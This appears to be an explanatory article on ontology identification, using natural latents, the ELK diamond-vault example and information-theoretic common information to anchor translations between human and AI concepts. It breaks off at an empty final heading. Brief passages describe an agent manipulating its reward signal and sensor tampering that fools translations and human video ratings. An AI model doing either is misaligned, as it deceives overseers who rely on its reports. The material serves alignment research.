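# Shared variables as anchors for translating between human and AI concepts

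## What is the problem of translating between human and AI concepts?

A person and an AI system can both predict a situation well and still describe it in different terms. A person thinks of a room as containing furniture, people and a door. A neural network trained on footage of the same room represents it with thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts in which its model describes the world, and *ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of one agent's model correspond to another agent's concepts. This task matters for AI safety because people state goals and questions in human concepts, while an AI system computes with its own. One proposal is to start from variables that both the person and the AI system can recover, and use them as fixed points for translating the rest.

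Much of an ontology consists of *latent variables*, or latents, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly, as a doctor explains a fever by an infection. A *view* is one body of data about a situation, such as a camera feed, a person's observations or the internal state of an AI. An *anchor* is a variable that someone could recover from both a person's observations and an AI's internal state, and so use to match the two ontologies at one point.

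*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an example in which an AI runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond, and the owner watches the room through a camera. Suppose that the AI receives the same video plus readings from other sensors, such as a thermometer and a scale under the diamond's pedestal. The owner's view is the video, and the AI's view is its internal state. Whether the door is open is a plausible anchor, since the owner can see it and the AI needs it to predict the video. The diamond is harder to translate because the two models may represent it differently. The owner's model gives it a location, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", whereas the AI's model might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A translation would then search the points for the diamond and return whichever of the owner's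 locations contains those coordinates. If a thief feeds old footage to the camera, the video stays the same but the scale reads empty, so the two views disagree about whether the diamond is still there, which is what the owner wants to know.

### Why good prediction does not fix a translation

Two models can predict equally well without containing the same concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* has a toy case in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, Bob models the same numbers with a big neural net, and their predictions match. A similar case with a coin can be checked by hand. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the outset. Bob only keeps a tally, and after *h* heads in *n* flips he gives the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. To get the probability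 of two heads in a row, Alice averages *p*² over all values of *p*, while Bob multiplies 1/2 by 2/3. Both get 1/3. Their predictions agree for every sequence of flips, even though Bob's model has no variable for the coin's bias. After many flips, the fraction of heads in Bob's tally settles near the value of *p* that Alice would infer, which is a translation of sorts, but one has to look inside Bob's model to find it.

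A translation between two models' concepts can be wrong even when both models have the same number of concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with "Latin" and "English" concepts. The translation is formally sound, and every path through the diagram gives the same answer, but each Latin concept is paired with its English opposite: *unum* with "zero" and *nulla* with "one". Selecting the right pairing therefore requires something besides this formal consistency. The example uses a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen variable from another model's internal activations, and then swaps the labels.

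The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the classic case for this kind of problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is present its parts are too. Quine argued that the translator can't settle the question by pointing at the ear, then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the test assumes a translation for "is the same as". If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes is compatible with both readings.

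Quine drew a stronger conclusion from this than the coin example supports. *Underdetermination* means that many theories fit all the evidence, and it applies to physics too. *Indeterminacy* is the further claim that no fact determines which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no worse off than any other science. Quine replied that rival translations would remain even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. His reply depends on which facts count as relevant, and he counted only the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent. Someone studying an AI system has more evidence, because they can inspect its internal state and experiment on it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites Quine for the point that models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures, which requires only underdetermination. The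 paper also observes that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of narrowing down possible meanings before they hear the word. Quine never doubted that translation works in practice. His translator picks "rabbit" by assuming that the speaker sees the world much as she does, which is harder to assume of a neural network.

Mathematical results show that prediction can constrain the inside of a network more than the coin example suggests. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a class of models that includes GPT-style language models and under an assumption about those models, identical output distributions force the representations to match up to an invertible linear transformation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) explains that such a model,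 if perfectly optimised on infinite data, would therefore have the same representation in its penultimate layer on every training run, up to an unknown linear map. It also extends an approximate version of the result to earlier layers.

Real training is neither perfect nor infinite, though, so models' outputs agree only approximately, which guarantees much less about their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* gives an example of two models with highly dissimilar representations whose outputs differ by only a small KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Even when a linear map relates two models' representations, it can mix every axis with every other, so somebody still has to find it. These results also compare only networks of the same family with each other, so they don't show how any of them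 compares with a person.

### From ontological crises to ontology identification

The first written treatment of this problem that Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers a single agent that replaces its own model of the world. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of holding a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal can no longer be defined in the same terms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Defining goals over sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the readings survive any change of model, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the environment, and a reward signal is a proxy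 that the agent may manipulate.

His remedy was a map φ from each state of the new ontology *O*₁ to a probability distribution over states of the old ontology *O*₀. If *U* is a utility function that scores each state of *O*₀, then *U*∘φ, which applies φ first and then *U*, scores the states of *O*₁.

To choose φ, de Blanc considered only models with finitely many hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*₀ˣ gives the old model's probabilities of moving between states, and *T*₁ˣ gives the new model's. He added a return map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and required that each model be able to simulate the other. If we start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old ontology, take the action there and translate back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. So φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should approximate *T*₁ˣ, and in the other direction φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹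 should approximate *T*₀ˣ. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match after translation. A search program then looks for the pair of maps that minimizes the total KL divergence.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It mapped the middle square, which has no counterpart, to the two old interior squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

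In both models, each end square produces a reading that no other square does, so the readings match the ends across the models, and the moves then match the interior squares by their distance from the ends. The shared readings serve as anchors here, and relying on them is also the method's weakness. Christiano and colleagues note that if someone has tampered with the sensors so that state X looks to a person like state Y, mapping X to Y scores better under the criterion, because it reproduces the dynamics the person expects. In the vault, "diamond gone, old footage playing" would translate as "diamond on the pedestal". De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

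*Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible. This goal looks easy to define, since diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Programmers could still fail to specify it because they do not know what carbon is ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents it. The entry uses the example of AIXI-tl, an idealised agent whose hypotheses are all computer programs up to a certain length and running time. The programmers can interpret a program's outputs, since these must match the format of the agent's webcam. But there is no general rule for taking an arbitrary program that predicts the webcam well and working out from its code the number of diamonds in the world.

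Suppose the programmers allow the agent only hypotheses made of classical atoms, so that counting diamonds is trivial. In a quantum world, the simplest such hypothesis that fits the data is a giant computer built of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that houses the computer. The sensible alternative is for the agent to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reports no candidate formula for it. Even with a perfect map, part of the difficulty would remain, because an agent that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and its old concept doesn't determine the answer.

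Neither scenario needs exotic physics, and according to Arbital the problem should arise much earlier, whenever an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the things it cares about. Christiano and colleagues moved the discussion to models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that produces today's neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues thought a clean mismatch, such as one between atoms and solid bodies, was a useful illustration but unlikely to occur. They worried more about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal quantities are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts. They did not know how much this mapping problem, called ontology identification, matters. It might be 50%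 or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting an AI to report what its model contains.

Most plans for giving an AI human goals arguably run into this problem somewhere. Suppose researchers learn a person's values as a function *U*_human. Its inputs are states as the person conceives them, such as the diamond being on its pedestal. An AI that plans needs a function *U*_AI whose inputs are states in its own model. The two connect only through a translation τ from the AI's states to the person's, so that *U*_AI = *U*_human∘τ. This is de Blanc's construction with the AI's ontology in place of the new physics. A plan that doesn't specify τ still uses one implicitly. When people train a system by rating videos of its behaviour, for example, the implicit translation is "whatever a viewer would believe on seeing this video", and the thief with the old footage defeats it. A better psychology of human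 error would not supply τ either, because even a perfect account of what the person wants would be in the person's terms.

Even if this argument is correct, the problem may not need separate study. Machine learning works despite impossibility theorems about learning in general, and training may produce the right translation by default. But default translation has no record of success comparable to machine learning's in cases where the person cannot check the answer. Plans that rely on an AI accepting correction, and less on its having a full model of human values, may also need less translation.

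### Shared variables as fixed points

The proposal has three steps: find variables that both the person's observations and the AI's internal state determine, fix the translation at those variables, and extend it to other concepts through their relations to the fixed ones. Its theoretical support comes largely from work on *natural latents*, which are variables that meet two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation must exist when those conditions hold. Observations and internal states seldom determine a variable perfectly, so the proposal also needs a measure of the missing information, which information theory gives in bits.

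The *entropy* of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about it before anyone looks. The state of the vault door has an entropy of 1 bit if the door is equally likely to be open or closed, and 0 bits if it is welded shut. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. When both door states are equally likely, a working camera leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, a dead camera leaves 1 bit, and a camera that shows the wrong state one time in ten leaves about 0.47 bits. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. For these cameras, it is 1 bit, 0 bits and about 0.53 bits, respectively.

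A variable is *redundant* over several sources if each source alone determines it. The redundancy error is the conditional entropy of the variable given a source. Wentworth and Lorell mostly consider redundancy across parts of the world. For example, one can tell the colour of a bicycle from any of several small patches of a photograph, and the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any of several well-separated chunks of it. An anchor instead needs redundancy across observers, meaning that the person's view and the AI's view each determine the variable.

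A variable can be redundant across parts of the world without being observable to both the person and the AI, and vice versa. The air temperature in the vault is the same in every corner, but the video does not show it and only the AI has a thermometer. Conversely, the person and the AI can both detect whether a single warning lamp by the door is lit, but no other part of the room carries that information.

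A result about one kind is easy to cite in support of the other because the formulas look alike. For example, Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about two sources, X₁ and X₂. Their mathematics does not require the sources to be separate regions of space, so X₁ could be the person's video and X₂ the AI's internal state. But the vault's owner makes no predictions about a neural network's activations, so the theorem would not apply to that case.

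## Why would a redundantly encoded variable fix a translation?

If anyone can read a fact off either of two parts of the world, an agent that accounts for how those parts are related must have that fact somewhere in its model, however strange the rest of the model is. Wentworth and Lorell turned this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂. In the vault, X₁ could be film of the left half of the room and X₂ film of the right half.

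Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model with its own latents, which we can bundle into a single variable for each agent, A for Alice and B for Bob. The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the observables, meaning that they give every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. It also assumes that each agent's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent under that agent's own model. Someone who already knows the latent then learns nothing about the right half of the room from watching the left. The definitions are as follows:

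- A latent L *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L). The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|L), the average mutual information that remains between the observables for someone who knows L.
- A variable R is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The redundancy errors are H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂).
- A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant, exactly or to within small errors.

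Suppose the two halves of the vault have nothing in common except the ceiling light, which makes both bright or both dark. Alice's latent is whether the light is on. It mediates, because everything else in one half is unrelated to the other, and it is redundant, because either film shows it. Bob's model has one variable for whether the power is on and another for whether the switch is closed, but none for the light. Together, his two variables also mediate. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, since the light is on exactly when the power is on and the switch is closed. According to the theorem, such a function must exist for any latents Bob uses, provided they mediate.

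*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives two extreme cases that show why both conditions matter. A latent that never varies is trivially redundant, but it explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A latent with a different value for every pair of observations mediates perfectly, but it is full of detail found in only one of the observables. A natural latent has enough information to explain the dependence and no information found in only one observable.

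### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Let L be any mediator and R any redundant variable. If L did not determine R, then for some value of L, R could still take two values, say "bright" and "dark". Someone who knew that value of L and then looked at X₁ could work out R, and would learn something about X₂, because R is also a function of X₂. But mediation means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once L is known. Each value of L therefore allows only one value of R, so R is a function of L. Wentworth and Lorell picture L as a pipe between X₁ and X₂, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

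When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but the chain rule for entropy is enough. The uncertainty about R for someone who knows L splits into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R|L) = I(R;X₁|L) + H(R|L,X₁)

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), since extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average. For the other term, X₁ carries at least as much information about R and X₂ together as it does about R alone, so a second use of the chain rule gives

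I(R;X₁|L) ≤ I(R,X₂;X₁|L) = I(X₂;X₁|L) + I(R;X₁|L,X₂)

The final term is at most H(R|L,X₂), because knowing X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about R than remains once L and X₂ are known. H(R|L,X₂) is in turn at most H(R|X₂). Adding the pieces gives the bound. If all three errors are zero, then H(R|L) = 0, as in the exact case.

The proof uses a joint distribution over L, R and the observables. If L comes from Bob's model and R from Alice's, neither model includes such a distribution. But the mediation error involves only Bob's latent and the observables, and the redundancy errors involve only Alice's latent and the observables, so the bound holds for any joint distribution that matches both models. One simple choice is to treat L and R as independent given X₁ and X₂.

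The theorem needs at least two observables. With only one, there is nothing to mediate, so even a constant counts as a mediator, and a constant determines nothing. With more than two, R only has to be redundant over some pair of them, as Wentworth and Lorell confirmed to a reader, so one can choose the pair with the smallest errors.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent N is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable. In this sense N is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

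A gas at equilibrium illustrates both properties. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks. Either chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature and pressure. Given these two numbers, the molecular details of one chunk are practically independent of those of the other, because chaotic motion has wiped out any other connection. Temperature and pressure together are therefore approximately a natural latent. Whether the temperature exceeds 50°C is a redundant variable with less information, and the temperature determines it. The complete history of the gas between the two chunks is a mediator with far more information, and it must determine the temperature and pressure.

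Suppose N and N′ are both natural latents over the same observables. N mediates and N′ is redundant, so N determines N′, and by the same argument N′ determines N. If each has a mediation error of at most *m* and redundancy errors of at most *r*, then each leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of the other unknown. In the *Visual Guide*, Alice sorts flowers into tulips and sunflowers, while Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour. Both sortings explain why height and colour are correlated, and a flower's height or colour alone is enough to place it in either sorting. The two sortings therefore agree except on borderline flowers. *A Summary of Condensation* (2026) shows that this agreement between natural latents is a special case of a theorem for latents that come in several pieces.

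Tying both concepts to the same observables also prevents pairing each word with its opposite, as in the Latin example where *unum* meant "zero". Alice and Bob can each sort a flower by its height, so a single tulip that Bob calls a snark is enough to match the names, provided Alice can find out how Bob sorts it.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem combines these results. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that Alice's latent A mediates. Then A is a function of every mediating latent B that Bob could have if and only if A is a natural latent.

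One direction follows directly. If A is natural, then A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty under Alice's probabilities. Bob assigns the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂ as Alice does, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty in his model too. His latent B mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a mediator determines every redundant variable, so B determines A.

For the converse, suppose that Alice has the guarantee for every possible Bob. One possible Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, since once X₁ is known, it is a constant and carries no further information about X₂. Alice's guarantee covers this Bob, so X₁ must determine A. Another Bob uses X₂ as his latent, so X₂ must also determine A. A is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural. A system that predicts the second half of a recording from the first would be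 like the first Bob if it stored the first half word for word.

The approximate version works the same way. If every exact mediator leaves at most ε bits of A unknown, then so do X₁ and X₂, and both redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, then every exact mediator leaves at most 2ε bits of A unknown.

The statement has two requirements that are easy to overlook. A must mediate, because a constant is a function of anything Bob could have but is useless as a concept. The guarantee must also cover every Bob. If Alice were an electrician too, with latents for the power and the switch, she could translate these into the model of a Bob who has the same two variables. But when the room is dark, the film doesn't show which of the two is off, and a Bob whose only latent is the light has nothing to translate them into. Concepts that are not natural latents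 may still translate between particular agents, but agreement about the observables does not guarantee it.

### How large the errors are for coins and dice

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. Let L be the bias, X₁ and X₂ the two batches of flips, and R the median of the first batch.

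The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The first batch determines R exactly. The second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of R unknown, which Wentworth and Lorell calculate by summing over all possible pairs of results. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a prior probability of 0.06 and leaves roughly one bit unknown when it happens, for an average of about 0.06 bits.

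The paper counts the larger redundancy error twice and concludes that the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of R unknown. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual figure is about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the first batch somewhat better than a second batch does. If a yes-or-no variable has an average uncertainty of *h* bits, the best guess is wrong at most *h*/2 of the time, so the 0.058-bit bound limits mistakes to about 3%.

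The theorem also applies to the Bob who kept only a tally of heads. He predicts later flips using only the first batch's tally, so the tally mediates between the batches. It must contain whatever could be learned about the coin from either batch.

Wentworth and Lorell also describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two long runs of rolls. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adds the qualification "to reasonable precision", which matters because a bias has endless digits and no finite run can reveal them all. The redundancy error is therefore small only if the bias is rounded. Suppose we sort Carol's coin by which tenth of the scale contains the share of heads in the first batch. This variable has 3.3 bits of entropy, and the second batch leaves about 0.44 bits of it unknown, mostly when the share is close to a boundary. It also doesn't mediate very well,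 because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and roughly 1 bit of this concerns where the bias lies within its tenth. A finer scale would reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error. Longer batches would not remove this trade-off, because they would also share finer digits of the bias.

Replacing the bias with the exact total number of heads in both batches would not help. Anyone who knows the total and the first batch can find the number of heads in the second by subtraction, so the batches are dependent given the total. Wentworth and Lorell say that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this kind of excess precision.

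Sometimes no natural latent exists. For three single flips of a coin of unknown bias, a redundant variable would have to be a function of each flip, and the only functions of one flip are a constant and the flip itself. The other flips don't determine that flip, and a constant doesn't mediate, because the flips are correlated through the bias. The solution is to group observations into larger parts, as Carol does with her batches. Grouping also helps when there are many observables, because the paper's error bound grows with their number. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend using two runs of 500.

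In the exact case, a natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty and are independent given the shared value. The information in the largest such constraint is the common information of Gács and Körner. Readings from real sensors seldom satisfy any constraint with certainty, so most natural latents of interest are approximate.

Wentworth and Lorell's older definition of a natural latent has a weaker redundancy condition. It requires only that someone who has seen X₁ learns nothing more about the latent from X₂, and vice versa, even if neither reveals the latent. A reader's example is a temperature that affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If both happen in the same range of temperatures, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't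 know the exact temperature. In this case a variable of the stricter kind also exists, namely whether the temperature is in that range.

Whether such a variable always exists was harder to settle. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. Lorell then published a computer-checked proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026). It shows that for any latent of the weaker kind, some function of the observables meets the stricter conditions with a total error at most 1,771 times that latent's. Readers later reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the best possible value is about 2. With a factor of 96, the weaker latent's total error must be about 0.01 bits or less to guarantee an error of at most 1 bit under the stricter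 conditions.

### What each side of a translation needs

Translating in one direction does not require either variable to be a full natural latent. The bound on H(R|L) contains no mediation error for R and no redundancy error for L. So if R is a person's concept and L is an AI's latent, the person's concept only has to be redundant and the AI's latent only has to mediate. The AI's latent may contain a great deal that the person does not understand, just as Alice would not understand what Bob knows about the wiring.

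*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a neural net trained to predict the rolls of a biased die. If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they must approximately encode the bias, whatever else they encode. If a researcher finds activations that can be determined from either batch alone, the bias determines them, but they may contain only part of it, such as how often a roll comes up 1 or 2. Activations that pass both tests are approximately equivalent to the bias.

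A reader of the 2025 paper suggested a use for the one-sided case. Suppose a person and an AI start with the same predictions about something neither has observed. The AI then gathers evidence and updates its latent, and the person infers the concept they care about from that latent without making the observation. In the vault, Bob might learn from the electricity company that the power is off, and Alice could conclude that the room is dark without watching the film. The news does not change the translation from Bob's variables to hers. The same reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine, such as whether the diamond is genuine. Such concepts are not redundant, so the theorem does not cover them.

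Mediation, the condition the AI must meet, is easiest to check for a system that reads X₁, compresses it into an internal state S and predicts X₂ from S alone. Here the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|S) equals H(X₂|S) − H(X₂|X₁), the number of bits about X₂ that the compression lost. If S keeps everything in X₁ that helps to predict X₂, it must contain every variable that is redundant over X₁ and X₂. So a network that perfectly predicts film of one half of the vault from film of the other half must represent whether the light is on.

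But this argument weakens quickly when the prediction is imperfect, because the loss adds up over everything in X₂. If a network loses a thousandth of a bit on each of a million pixels, the mediation error could be as large as 1,000 bits, which would make the bound useless for a 1-bit variable. It is also hard to tell how much a network has lost, because nobody knows H(X₂|X₁) for real film. In the discussion of their paper, a reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side criticized such shortcuts, saying that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency.

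### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it does not give a way to find or compute that function. Entropy measures how much information is present, not how hard it is to extract, so Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, for example. The copy would contain the same information as X₁, so it would still mediate and still determine whether the light is on, but finding out whether the light is on could require breaking the encryption.

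A small error in bits can also mean complete failure on rare events, so an error bound is informative only when compared with the entropy of the concept. Suppose thieves take the diamond on one night in a thousand. Whether they have taken it tonight has only about 0.011 bits of entropy. If a theorem guarantees that the AI's latent leaves at most 0.058 bits of this variable unknown, as in Carol's example, the latent could satisfy the guarantee without containing any information about the theft.

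The agents need to agree only about the two observables, X₁ and X₂. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* notes that they may have learned from different data and may disagree about everything else. But the theorem requires their probabilities for X₁ and X₂ to be identical, and even slightly different predictions can sometimes break the guarantee.

Alice and Bob must also split the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, because the split affects which concepts are natural. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Two chunks of gas inside one piston share temperature and pressure. But if each piston is an observable, only the pressure is a natural latent, since the pistons can have different temperatures. They expect location in space and time to determine most of the split, because any physical agent's sensors are in particular places at particular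 times. They also expect many different splits to yield approximately the same latents, as different pairs of distant chunks in a single body of gas do. This seems plausible for gases, but they have not proved it for everyday concepts.

Many concepts are not redundant over small parts. Whether two fair coins match, for example, can't be inferred from either coin alone. Because the flips are independent, a constant mediates between them, but it provides none of the 1 bit of information about whether they match. A reader raised the same difficulty about dogs. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "this is a dog" is not redundant over atoms. It might be redundant over larger pieces, such as the dog's face and its bark, or over random samples of 2% of its atoms. Wentworth and Lorell described the right condition for such cases as an active topic of research.

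### From parts of the world to observers

So far X₁ and X₂ have been parts of the world, but an anchor needs redundancy across observers. Wentworth and Lorell's account of language suggests how redundancy across parts of the world could lead to redundancy across observers. People agree on what "dog" means even though they have seen different dogs. If any large sample of dogs reveals what dogs are generally like, two people who have seen different samples can arrive at the same concept.

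Even if an AI's training data reveals what dogs are like, its internal state may discard some of that information, and no amount of processing can restore what is lost. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited memory to keep natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that preserve all the information one part of the world provides about another. But this is only an expectation about how systems develop, and it assumes that the system needs to predict one of those parts from the other.

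Now let X₁ be the person's observations and X₂ the AI's internal state. A redundant variable R is then exactly an anchor. When X₁ and X₂ were parts of the world, the theorem proved that the AI's latent determines the person's concept. Here, calling R redundant already assumes that the AI's state determines R, so the theorem can't establish it. Someone has to establish it by measurement, for instance with a probe.

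The theorem constrains what anchors can be about, because any variable that mediates between the person's observations and the AI's state must determine every anchor. If the owner and the AI watch the vault through separate sensors whose faults are unrelated, the state of the room mediates, so every anchor is a fact about the room. But if both receive the same video, the video also mediates, and an anchor might only be a fact about pixels. When the thief plays old footage, "the video shows a diamond" remains a perfect anchor but is a poor translation of "the diamond is there".

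The assumption of agreement also needs replacing. A researcher could record many situations, each with the person's observations and the AI's state, and estimate the joint distribution from these pairs. The bound on H(R|L) holds for that distribution because its proof uses only the rules of entropy. By the result about two natural latents, if two researchers study the same pairs and each finds a natural latent, they have found the same information. Neither can conclude anything about situations unlike those recorded, so if no thief has ever played old footage to the camera, the bound does not cover the first night one does.

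## How much can two noisy views share?

A person's observations and an AI's internal state usually both contain noise. Information theory has two classical ways to define what two noisy variables share. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked what two observers can each work out from their own data and be certain to agree on. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked for the simplest variable that explains why the data are related. The first question corresponds to redundancy and the second to mediation, the two conditions for a natural latent. The answers can coincide without noise, but noise makes them differ, and the size of the difference limits how good a natural latent can be.

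### What both observers can be certain of

dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for a Python library, presents the first idea as a game. Each player sees one variable and writes down a symbol without talking to the other. The symbols must always match, and the players want them to carry as much information as possible. The entropy of the symbol under the best strategy is the Gács–Körner common information, K.

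We can compute K from a graph that has a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between any two values that can occur together. The players must write the same symbol for two values joined by a line, so they must use one symbol throughout each connected component. They can use different symbols for different components. K is the entropy of the component's label.

In dit's example, each player sees a number from 0 to 3. They both see 2 a quarter of the time and both see 3 another quarter. Otherwise each sees 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. A player who sees 0 can't tell whether the other sees 0 or 1, so the players have to treat these two numbers alike. The graph has three components, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and K is 1.5 bits.

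A little noise can merge all the components. Suppose the owner of the vault and the AI each have a reading of whether the door is open, with both states equally likely. If the readings always match, K is 1 bit. Now suppose a fault replaces the AI's reading with a coin toss 1% of the time. The readings differ in only one case in 200, but K depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how likely they are. All four combinations are now possible, so the graph has a single component and K falls to 0. Mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

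This result rules out certainty, but the two views can still agree very reliably. If each view instead has 11 readings of the door, each independently wrong 10% of the time, K is still 0, but a majority vote within either view is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

### What it takes to explain the dependence

Wyner's common information, C, is the smallest value of I(L;X₁,X₂) over all latents L that make X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. It is the least information that a perfect mediator can carry about the two views together. *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (Sula and Gastpar, 2021) describes two practical meanings. If a sender compresses two related files for two receivers, using one shared message and a private message for each, C is the size of the smallest shared message that allows efficient lossless compression. If two separate processors must generate random data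 with the required dependence, C is the number of random bits they must share.

Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. X₁ is itself a mediator that carries 1 bit. Wyner's solution is a hidden bit, of which X₁ and X₂ are both noisy copies, each wrong 5.3% of the time. Their errors are independent, so X₁ and X₂ disagree with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 10%, as required. Let h(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. X₁ and X₂ have a joint entropy of 1 + h(0.1) = 1.469 bits, of which the independent errors account for 2h(0.053) = 0.596 bits. This leaves C = 0.873 bits, although the mutual information is only 0.531 bits. Explaining the dependence takes more information than X₁ and X₂ share, because together they give more information about the hidden bit than either gives about the other.

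Mutual information always lies between the other two measures:

K ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C

Anything both observers can compute is part of the information X₁ gives about X₂, so K cannot exceed the mutual information. All of that information must pass through a mediator, so the mediator must carry at least that much.

| Two views | K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fair bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
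| Numbers from 0 to 3, as in the game above | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fair bits, one replaced by a coin toss 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Fair bits, one flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent exists if and only if all three measures are equal. A natural latent N is a function of each view, so its entropy is at most K, and it mediates, so its entropy is at least C. Since C cannot be less than K, all three measures must equal H(N). Conversely, let V be the label of the component. The chain rule gives I(X₁;X₂) = H(V) + I(X₁;X₂|V). If K equals the mutual information, the last term is 0, so V mediates and is a natural latent. The first two rows of the table have an exact natural latent, and the other two can have only approximate ones.

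### The two kinds of error are linked

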